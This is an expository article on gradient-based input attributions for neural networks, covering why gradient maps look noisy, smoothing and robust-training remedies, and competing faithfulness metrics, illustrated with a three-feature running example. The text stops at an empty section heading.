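# Noise Reduction and Faithfulness Tests for Gradient-Based Input Attributions

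## What an input attribution is

An input attribution is a list of scores, one for each element, or feature, of a neural network's input, meant to measure how much that feature mattered to one output of the network. The features of a photograph are its pixels, and researchers usually display their scores as a heat map of the same shape as the picture. The features of a sentence are words or pieces of words, and those of a loan application are the entries on the form. Many attribution methods start from the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each feature, because the software that trains neural networks already computes gradients. Gradient maps of image classifiers tend to look grainy, with speckles over parts of the picture that seem irrelevant, and researchers have proposed many ways to clean them. Researchers disagree about whether a cleaner map also describes the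 model more accurately.

People want attributions mostly for practical reasons. A developer may suspect that a classifier recognises one kind of picture by a watermark on the training examples. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe a similar case, in which a car classifier relies on the highway behind the car. Such a classifier can score well in testing and fail once the background changes. The textbook also imagines ten AI doctors who all diagnose stomach cancer, and remarks that most people would want to see the cancer in the scan before starting chemotherapy. In lending, reasons can be a legal requirement. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's interpretation of its rules on credit notices, a lender who refuses an application must disclose the principal reasons. These must be factors that the lender actually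 scored, even if the applicant cannot see how one of them, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness. In the European Union, people have a right to an explanation of an automated credit assessment that lets them understand and challenge it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone operator had turned away.

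### From features to a score

A classifier is a function. It takes a list of features x = (x1, ..., xn) and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class it knows. A further step, the softmax, turns the logits S into probabilities P that add up to one:

P(class c) = exp(S_c) / (sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k)

An attribution explains a single number, and there are two good reasons to choose the logit over the probability. First, a probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. For this reason, when Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images to maximise a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they optimised the logit, since optimising the probability gave poor pictures. Second, a probability cannot exceed 1, so one feature's attribution can shrink when another feature grows. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016)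 illustrates this with a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of the softmax, applied to x1 + x2. When both features are 0, the output is 0.5. Raising x1 to 100 brings the output to 1, so x1 is credited with the whole increase of 0.5. If x2 is also raised to 100, the output stays at 1 and the same 0.5 is split between the two features, so x1's attribution drops to 0.25 even though x1 hasn't changed. Measured before the sigmoid, x1 contributes 100 in both cases.

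A network computes its logits from the features through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which outputs zero when its input z is negative (off) and passes z on unchanged otherwise (on). For a fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, each logit is a linear function of the features plus a constant. All inputs that produce the same pattern form a linear region, a flat-sided cell of input space, so the graph of each logit is a surface of flat facets joined at their edges.

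*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the largest number of facets a ReLU network can have grows exponentially with its depth. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) counts the regions of trained networks on a two-dimensional slice of input space, a plane through three images from different classes. It reports 12,817 regions for a small classifier of handwritten digits and 78,178 for one that classifies pictures of clothing. The gradient is constant inside a region but can jump at the border, so a gradient that describes one facet exactly may not describe the next.

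Backpropagation computes the gradient, which is the slope of the logit with respect to each input feature. It starts at the logit and works back through the layers by the chain rule, multiplying at each step by the weights and by the slope of each nonlinearity. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the result as a sum over all paths from a feature to the output, where each path adds the product of the weights and slopes along it. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so a path through any inactive unit adds nothing. One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for all features, however many there are. Deleting features one at a time and observing the output requires a new forward pass for each deletion, and Ancona and colleagues mention a method of this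 sort that can take hours on a single image.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the plain gradient map for image classifiers. They started from the linear case, where a class score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function (its first-order Taylor expansion) approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Each pixel's score in the map is the absolute value of its gradient or, in a colour image, the largest absolute value across its colour channels. A small change to a high-scoring pixel affects the class score more than the same change to a low-scoring one.

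Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they had some evidence. They used the map to seed a colour-based segmentation of the image, drew a box around the result, and entered the boxes in a 2013 object localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, even though they had trained the network on image labels alone, with no object locations. So the gradient contains real information about where things are. The segmentation step did some of the work, though, and a contest about where the object is does not establish which pixels the network used. (The maps they published were also averages over ten crops and reflections of each image, an early and incidental case of smoothing.)

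What the gradient measures is sensitivity: how fast the output changes when a feature moves very slightly. Many users want something else, a contribution, which is the share of the output that one can credit to a feature. Ancona and colleagues, who call the two "local" and "global" attribution, separate them with a model of an investor's capital after ten years:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

Suppose the investor has put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, for a final capital of $115,000. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into x2. But most of the capital came from x1, since the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000. Sensitivities and contributions rank the two inputs in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. A person who wants to know how to alter an input needs sensitivities, as does an attacker looking for the smallest change that will fool a classifier.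 Contributions are the natural choice for explaining why the output is what it is.

The simplest way to get from one to the other is gradient times input, which multiplies each slope by the value of its feature, as in the investor example. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero, and they found that it improves considerably on plain gradient maps. The estimate is exact in a linear model. It keeps the sign, so it can show evidence against a class as well as for it. With images, multiplying a grainy gradient by a sharp photograph lets the photograph's outlines show through, and Ancona and colleagues note that nobody can say how much of the extra sharpness comes from those outlines. A pixel with the value zero always gets a score of zero, regardless of how the network uses it.

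### Baselines, completeness and saturation

To credit a feature with a share of the output, one has to say what the output would have been without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a baseline x', a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. They defend this by analogy with blame, in which people implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For an object classifier, they suggest a black image as the baseline. Lenders can choose the reasons for a refusal in a similar way. One method the CFPB accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who just passed. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that gradient times input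 also has a baseline, because it implicitly compares the input with all zeros.

The choice of baseline can change the attribution even when the model and prediction stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of the model f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), the two features play identical roles, so an even split of (1/2, 1/2) is reasonable. If the baseline is (1, 0), only x2 differs from the input, so the attribution is (0, 1). The survey concludes more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that users should know which ones a map relies on.

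Given a baseline, one can ask that the books balance. Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

a1 + a2 + ... + an = f(x) − f(x')

Shrikumar and colleagues call the same property "summation-to-delta". It is a weak requirement because it fixes only the sum of the attributions, not how that sum is divided among the inputs. An attribution could assign the entire difference to one arbitrary pixel and still be complete.

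Gradients fail to meet even this modest demand when a model saturates, meaning that the input lies in a flat region although the features did produce the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2, the gradient is zero even though the feature has raised the output from 0 to 1. The 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues has a two-feature version, which goes flat once the features add up to more than 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because the product is still zero. Saturation can also occur when the output is low. The 2016 paper has a small network in which two inputs of −1 switch off a ReLU and reduce the output from 0.5 to 0.1. The inactive unit blocks the gradient, so both inputs score zero even though they alone caused the change.

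### A running example

A function of three features is enough to show these problems together, and small enough to check by hand:

f(x1, x2, x3) = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.01·sin(500·x3)

Take the input x = (2, 1, 0) and the baseline x' = (0, 0, 0). The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so there is a difference of 1 to account for. The min term is the saturating network again, since min(1, s) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − s). The sine term adds a very steep ripple that is never more than 0.01 high. A ReLU network contains no sine, but short linear pieces that slope alternately up and down have the same effect.

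The only path from x1 to the output goes through a ReLU whose input is 1 − 3 = −2, so the unit is off and the slope for x1 is 0. The same holds for x2. The slope for x3 is 0.01 × 500 × cos(0) = 5.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in output when this feature alone returns to the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

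The gradient singles out x3, the one feature that can barely change the output. Raising x3 by 0.1 lowers the output by about 0.003, whereas a slope of 5, taken at face value, implies a rise of 0.5. Gradient times input removes the misleading 5 because x3 is zero, but it gives every feature an attribution of zero and so misses completeness by the full amount.

Deleting features one at a time works no better here. The output stays at 1 if either x1 or x2 is deleted, and falls to 0 only if both are. No three scores can match all of these effects, because x1 and x2 would each need a score of 0 to match the separate deletions, but their scores would need to sum to 1 to match the joint deletion. More generally, Ancona and colleagues prove that for the methods they study, including gradient times input, the scores match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves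 linearly. Most people would presumably accept scores that divide a credit of 1 between x1 and x2 and give x3 none. There are different ways to divide that credit, and one is to integrate the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input.

### Why there is usually nothing to check against

In the running example, anyone can see from the formula that x3 hardly matters. A network with millions of weights can't be read this way, and anyone who already knew which features it relied on would have little need for an attribution. This makes attributions hard to check, as Sundararajan and colleagues describe. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, their method marked pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The network may treat the leaf as evidence, which would be sensible because an object's setting often helps identify it, or the method may be at fault. A hand-drawn box around the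 butterfly can't show which explanation is right, because it records where the butterfly is and not what the network used. Sundararajan and colleagues report that none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, or either of these from the side effects of altering the image.

Plausibility is how convincing an attribution looks to a person, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model does. Ancona and colleagues warn that people judging by eye favour explanations close to what they expected, even when other methods may follow the network's behaviour more closely. For example, if a classifier relies on a watermark, a faithful map highlights the watermark and looks wrong to a person.

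Cleaning up gradients invites this confusion. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, says that gradients are generally noisy and that the resulting maps may show contributions from irrelevant features. But the 5 in the running example is the true slope of the function at that point, not a measurement error, even though it is useless for predicting the effect of any change in x3 larger than a few thousandths. Is the noise in a gradient map a fault in the map or a fact about the model? If no list of scores can match every deletion, what must an attribution get right to count as faithful? Does removing the noise make it more faithful? At (2, 1, 0), gradient times input removes the 5 and gives a list of zeros, but x1 and x2, which produced the whole output, still score zero.

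## What "noise" means and where it comes from

People who call a gradient map noisy can mean at least three things. The map may look grainy, with scores that jump from one pixel to the next. It may be unstable, changing when the input changes by an amount too small to see. Or it may be inaccurate, with scores that don't match the quantity they should measure, such as the effect of changing a pixel by a visible amount. We can see graininess in a single map and detect instability by comparing two, but to check accuracy we must first specify what the scores should measure.

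These faults can occur separately. A linear classifier whose weights look like speckle has a grainy gradient map, but the map never changes and it predicts the effect of every input change exactly. A model that depends only on a picture's average brightness, through a function with very fine ripples, has the same gradient at every pixel. Its map is therefore perfectly smooth, but the gradient can change sign when the picture brightens imperceptibly.

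Feature x3 of the running example is the hard case. Its slope is 5·cos(500·x3), which is 5 at x3 = 0, about 0.35 at 0.003 and about −4.95 at 0.006, so the gradient is unstable. Whether the 5 is also an error depends on the target. For a rise of 0.0001 in x3, it correctly predicts a rise of 0.0005 in the output. For the rise of 0.1 considered earlier, a score of 0 would be nearly correct, since the ripple is never more than 0.01 high. A single feature can't look grainy, but three neighbouring pixels could if each had its own ripple of this kind and their values were 0, 0.003 and 0.006. Their slopes would be the three above, which would look like random speckle on a heat map even though each is the exact gradient.

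Instability depends on curvature, the rate at which the slopes themselves change. For a model with a single smooth unit, f(x) = H(w·x), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the bound

‖∇f(x') − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H''| · ‖w‖² · ‖x' − x‖

The ripple has H(s) = 0.01·sin(s) and w = 500, so moving x3 by 0.001 can change its slope by up to 2.5. A ReLU has no curvature on either side of its kink, and its slope jumps at the kink, so the formula gives no useful bound for ReLU networks. How much the gradient changes from one linear region to another is what matters for these networks.

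### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied this in very small networks, with one number as input, one as output, and 200 ReLUs in each layer. They set the weights at random and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope behaved like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes resembled white noise, and knowing the slope at one input barely helped predict the slope at the next, an effect they call shattering.

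A gradient is a sum over the active paths from the input to the output. When the weights are random, the gradients at two inputs correlate only through paths that are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half of the units in a layer and that any two inputs share a quarter, so half of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other. The fraction of active paths that the two inputs share therefore halves at every layer, which gives a correlation of 1/2^L after L layers.

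The correlation decays more slowly in residual networks because their skip connections add each layer's input to its output. A skip connection passes the gradient back unchanged for both inputs, so each layer multiplies the gradient's variance by 1 + 1 = 2 and its covariance by 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. The correlation therefore falls to 3/4 of its value at each layer. Batch normalization, which rescales the units' outputs to a common mean and spread, slows the decay much further in these networks, especially when a small factor β also shrinks what each layer adds to the skip connection.

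| Network | Correlation after L layers | At 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | about 10^−30 |
| Residual, no batch normalization | (3/4)^L | about 3 × 10^−13 |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 1 | about 1/√L | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 0.1 | about 1/(β√L) | 0.7 |

This theorem doesn't quite explain why heat maps are noisy, although people often cite it for that. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting models, is one example. The theorem concerns networks with random weights, whereas people explain trained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. They were also studying why deep networks are hard to train, and the theorem compares pairs of typical data points rather than a picture and a slightly altered copy of it.

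### The case for removing the noise

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked at a trained classifier and argued that much of the noise is an artefact. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect the slopes to vary smoothly, and in a ReLU network they jump.
2. In a trained network the slopes do fluctuate strongly over distances too small to see.
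3. The picture looks the same and keeps its class throughout, so these fluctuations are essentially meaningless.
4. Therefore an average of the gradient over a small neighbourhood is more meaningful than the gradient at one point.

To support the second premise, they added faint random noise to a photograph and moved in a straight line from the original to the noisy copy. A person can't tell the two apart, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. But the gradient values for one pixel's red, green and blue channels changed substantially, even as a share of the largest gradient value in the image. This is one pixel in one picture, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure how common it is. The conclusion led to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

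The third premise is the doubtful one. A constant class doesn't show that the score is unaffected by the fluctuations, and an attacker looking for the smallest damaging change wants exactly these slopes. Smilkov and colleagues allow that scattered pixels may be "central to how the network is making a decision", and they call their account a conjecture.

The argument lacks a target, and *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) supplies one. It tests how well the gradient predicts the output after a finite change ε to the input, using the approximation f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x), before and after a low-pass filter removes the gradient's fine detail. In three image classifiers, the filtered gradients predicted the output almost as well as the raw ones, while all-zero, shuffled and random gradients did clearly worse. For this target, then, the fine detail contributes little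 and can fairly be called noise. Muzellec and colleagues trace much of it to max-pooling and striding, operations that shrink the image inside the network. The result might differ for changes confined to a few isolated pixels, which depend more on fine detail.

### The case that the noise belongs to the model

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, take the opposite view, that a grainy map is an accurate sign of a jagged function. They measure graininess by the expected frequency of a map e:

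EF(e) = ∫ ω · S_e(ω) dω

Here S_e(ω) is the map's spatial power spectrum, the share of its variation that occurs at spatial frequency ω. EF is an average frequency, and it is higher for grainier maps because pixel-to-pixel speckle has a high frequency and broad shading has a low one. EF is computed from the ranks of the scores instead of their raw values, so that a few enormous values don't dominate.

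Their theorem links two kinds of frequency: how abruptly the output changes as pixel values change, and how abruptly the gradient map changes across the picture. In data whose neighbouring features are highly correlated, such as images, the high-frequency tail of the function's spectrum is proportional to that of the map's spectrum. Intuitively, as with the three rippled pixels above, neighbouring pixels have slightly different values, so a step across the picture is also a small step along the ripple, and a function with fine ripples produces slopes that jump between neighbours. The proof is limited because it treats the network as a kernel method, an approximation suited to very wide networks, and assumes that the learned features vary as gradually across the picture as the images do.

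The experiment is more persuasive because it changes the function and measures the effect on the map. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a version smoothed by a Gaussian, which they approximated by (1/β)·ln(1 + exp(βz)). Here β, which is unrelated to the β in residual networks, sets how sharply the function bends, and the function approaches the ReLU as β grows. They trained otherwise identical networks on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and larger photographs (Imagenette) at two resolutions, stopping each network at a fixed accuracy for its dataset. On every dataset, the expected frequency of the plain gradient rose with β on average. For one network on Imagenette, it was 0.390 × 10^−4 with ReLU and 0.202 × 10^−4 with β = 0.9. The map for β = 0.9 was the exact gradient of a smoother model, with no denoising applied.

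This shows that graininess comes at least partly from the function. The smoother networks reached the same accuracy as the jagged ones under the stopping rule, which suggests that the network doesn't need the ripples to classify. However, that accuracy was only 60% on Imagenette, and the smoother networks did worse without the stopping rule.

### The explanation gap

If the ripples are part of the function, a method that removes them from the map describes some other function. This is the surrogate model, f̃, a smoother function whose gradient the cleaned map in effect shows. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the total squared difference between the two gradients over the data:

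G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

Most methods never construct their surrogate explicitly, so the researchers use the absolute change in expected frequency, ΔEF = |EF(∇f) − EF(e)|, as a stand-in. The table gives ΔEF for the Imagenette networks, in units of 10^−4. It includes SmoothGrad, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from the baseline), guided backpropagation (which discards negative values in the backward pass), and Grad-CAM (which builds a coarse map from a late layer).

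| Method | EF, ReLU | ΔEF, ReLU | EF, β = 0.9 | ΔEF, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

In the ReLU network, the methods that give the smoothest maps also have the largest gaps. The gaps are small in the smoothed network, where there is little noise left to remove. The gap also depends on the architecture. SmoothGrad's gap is 0.017 for a standard residual network trained on ImageNet and 0.001 for a vision transformer.

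ΔEF is a weak measure of faithfulness. It compares the texture of two maps and ignores where their high scores lie, so turning a map upside down would produce a gap of zero. The plain gradient also gets a perfect score by definition, because ΔEF uses the gradient itself as the target. Muzellec and colleagues use finite changes as the target instead, which accounts for much of the disagreement. Suppose a method changes the score of x3 from 5 to 0. The squared difference between the gradients at that point is 25, which counts as a large gap. But the error in predicting the effect of a 0.1 rise in x3 falls from about 0.5 to 0.003. The 0 is therefore more useful for predicting visible changes, even though the 5 is the exact local slope.

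The findings on architecture also don't fit neatly with shattering. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' trained networks, depth had little effect on the high-frequency tail, and skip connections made it slightly heavier. In the theory of random networks, however, depth destroys gradient structure and skip connections preserve it. These results need not contradict each other, because the first concerns graininess within a map and the second concerns the correlation between gradients at different inputs. Still, shattering can't fully explain why heat maps look grainy.

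### Cleaner gradients through training

Adversarial training changes the noise in gradient maps, as we would expect if the noise comes partly from the model. This procedure alters each training example, within a small limit, to raise the network's loss as much as possible, and trains the network to classify the altered example correctly. It is meant to make networks robust, but it also makes their gradient maps sparser and closer to the outlines of objects.

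In adversarial training, the usual attacker may shift every pixel by at most ε. If the model is nearly linear over that range, the worst shift changes the output by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, so a network that resists the attack must keep this sum small. Penalties of this form tend to push many terms to zero, which explains the sparsity. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. As the numbers of examples and units grow and the attack budget shrinks to zero, training selects, from the classifiers with the lowest expected loss, one that minimises the average sum of absolute slopes plus a measure of complexity. In their experiments, deeper networks behaved similarly, and even a budget small enough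 to leave accuracy close to that of ordinary training made the gradients sparser. Training against attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change did not increase sparsity by their measure.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain why the remaining slopes look meaningful. Natural photographs fill only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel patterns, and most random changes to a photograph lead off it. A gradient can have a part that runs along this surface and a part that points away from it. They prove that, for very small random noise, the share of the output's squared change that comes from off-manifold noise equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. A model whose output doesn't change under off-manifold noise therefore has a gradient that runs along the surface and resembles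 a plausible change to a photograph.

Srinivas and colleagues also suggest why robust training has this effect. A penalty on the size of the gradient discourages sensitivity equally in all directions, but the classifier needs sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. Sensitivity in other directions doesn't help it fit the training data, so reducing that sensitivity does the least harm to its performance. On CIFAR-10, off-manifold sensitivity fell as the penalty increased, while sensitivity along the surface stayed about constant at first. With a stronger penalty, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate strengths, judged by their similarity to the output of a generative image model. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must behave this way.

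Adversarial training produces cleaner gradients, but it lowers accuracy, and the gradients are not better in every sense. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bhusal and colleagues, it reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9% to 80.5%. The maps became sparser, with the Gini index (higher when fewer pixels hold most of the score) rising from 0.49 to 0.68, and they changed less when the researchers added noise to the input. Relative to the change in the model's output, however, they became slightly less stable. This may be partly because a robust model's output changes less, so the same change in the map gives a larger ratio. In a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels, the plain gradient's faithfulness rose only from 0.20 to 0.23, and on two other datasets it did not improve at all. Yet when 65 graduate students rated such maps on a five-point scale for whether they gave enough information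 to understand the decision, the average rose from 2.08 to 2.99.

Robust training reduces noise without creating an explanation gap, because the gradient of a robust network is as exact as any other gradient. But it produces a different network, which makes different mistakes. Someone explaining a decision that an existing network has already made can't retrain it, and can only change how the map is computed.

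## What faithfulness requires

Whether a new way of computing a map is an improvement depends on what the map should match. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They concede that researchers have no standard way to define a model's reasoning process, which makes the definition of faithfulness hard to apply. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Anyone who can run the model can test this by altering the input and comparing the outputs with what the explanation implies.

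Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness has to be a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, so a critic can always find an input for which it is wrong. They think it is unproductive to refute a method with a counterexample, as many papers do. They would rather know for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use.

### Plausibility, stability and completeness

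Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show that a plausible explanation can be useful but entirely unfaithful. A system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the model more when the explanation looks sensible, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness tests should not use human ratings or human-marked answers.

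*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports a milder version of this in real models. Its benchmark contains seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. On movie reviews, the network's attention weights, which it uses to combine its words, agreed best with the human markings. They scored 0.417 on a measure of overlap, where random scores got 0.259 and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for altered texts, got 0.280. But removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for attention. On two of the other datasets, LIME came first on both measures.

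Stability and faithfulness are also separate properties. A method that returns the same scores for every input is perfectly stable but carries no information about any prediction, as Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Conversely, the slope of x3 in the running example is exact but unstable. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many researchers nevertheless assume that a faithful method must give similar explanations for similar decisions on similar inputs. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) cites a warning from Ju and colleagues that building tests on this assumption is risky.

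Completeness doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. In the running example, the scores (0, 0, 1) satisfy completeness but give all the credit to x3. Adding more axioms may not help. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, note that equal scores for every pixel can add up to the output, vary continuously with the input, and be identical for any two networks that compute the same function, without identifying any important pixels.

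### Formulas for faithfulness

Yeh and colleagues measure how well the scores φ predict the effect of changing the input:

infidelity = average over I of [ I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Here I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. The product I·φ multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature and sums the results to get the drop in output that the scores predict. Infidelity is therefore the mean squared error of this prediction, and lower is better.

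The choice of I largely determines which scores do best. Yeh and colleagues prove that for very small changes to one feature at a time, the best scores approach the gradient. If the only change is the full step from the input to the baseline, the best scores are those that satisfy completeness once multiplied by that step. (They also prove that smoothing an attribution can lower its infidelity under certain conditions.) The running example shows how much the size of the change matters. The table compares the slope of 5 for x3 with a score of 0:

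| Rise in x3 | Actual change in output | Change predicted by the slope | Squared error, slope of 5 | Squared error, score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0004998 | 0.0005 | 4 × 10^−14 | 2.5 × 10^−7 |
| 0.1 | −0.0026 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.000007 |

The slope does better for the small step and the zero for the large one, and they do equally well at a step of about 0.0038. Which map is faithful therefore depends on the size of change the user has in mind.

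Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, concerns the removal of whole features. An attribution a satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

sum of a_i over S = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to 0)

Sensitivity-n requires the scores of any n features to add up to the drop in output when those n features are removed together. With a baseline of zero, completeness is sensitivity-n with n equal to the total number of features. In the running example, the zeros from gradient times input satisfy sensitivity-1 but fail sensitivity-3, while the even split (1/2, 1/2, 0) fails sensitivity-1 but satisfies sensitivity-3.

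Since real networks violate the equation for most values of n, Ancona and colleagues draw 100 random sets of n features and compute the correlation between the two sides. This test is more lenient because correlation ignores scale and constant offsets. For the three pairs of features in the running example, the even split predicts drops of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the actual drops are 1, 0 and 0. The correlation is 1 even though two of the three predictions are wrong. Ancona and colleagues found that deleting features one at a time scored best for small sets, and they recommend integrated gradients and similar methods for the joint effects of larger sets.

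DeYoung and colleagues evaluate a rationale R, a selected set of words, using the probability p that the model gives to its original prediction:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed. Low sufficiency means the rationale alone supports the prediction almost as well as the full text, so lower is better, despite the name. To apply the formulas to a list of scores, DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-scoring words as the rationale. They either take as many words as people marked on average, or take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% in turn and average the results.

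If we treat the output of the running example as a probability and set removed features to 0, we get:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness can't distinguish x1 from the irrelevant x3, because x2 keeps the output at 1 when x1 is gone. Sufficiency can.

Both measures also depend on how the model handles text with words removed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that someone can exploit this by changing a model's responses to such text without changing its predictions on ordinary text. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of random attribution scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

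### Criteria that disagree

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on measuring explanation quality and sorts their metrics into 41 groups. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a function of four features, each present or absent. The output is 20 when all four are present, and 8, 17, 18 or 19 when only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4, respectively, is missing. With just two features present, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. The table compares three lists of scores. Infidelity is computed by removing one feature at a time, and the rationale is the top two features.

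| Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each list is best by one criterion. The criteria conflict because the features interact. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the output by 2 and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are in real networks.

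One response is to test the metrics. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Because the true ranking is unknown, the paper compares real explanations with random ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness had the highest diagnosticity. But users need to compare real methods with each other, and a metric that separates real explanations from random ones can still rank two real methods in the wrong order.

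Shanklin and colleagues instead describe every criterion by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number.

| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input after random changes | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Mean |
| Correlation test for sensitivity-n | Input without random sets of n features | Sum of scores, paired with actual drop | Correlation |
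| Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | Drop in output | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Rationale alone | Drop in output, low is good | Single comparison |

The two step sizes for x3 differ only in the comparisons. The assessment and the aggregation are the same, yet the ranking reverses.

### One requirement or several

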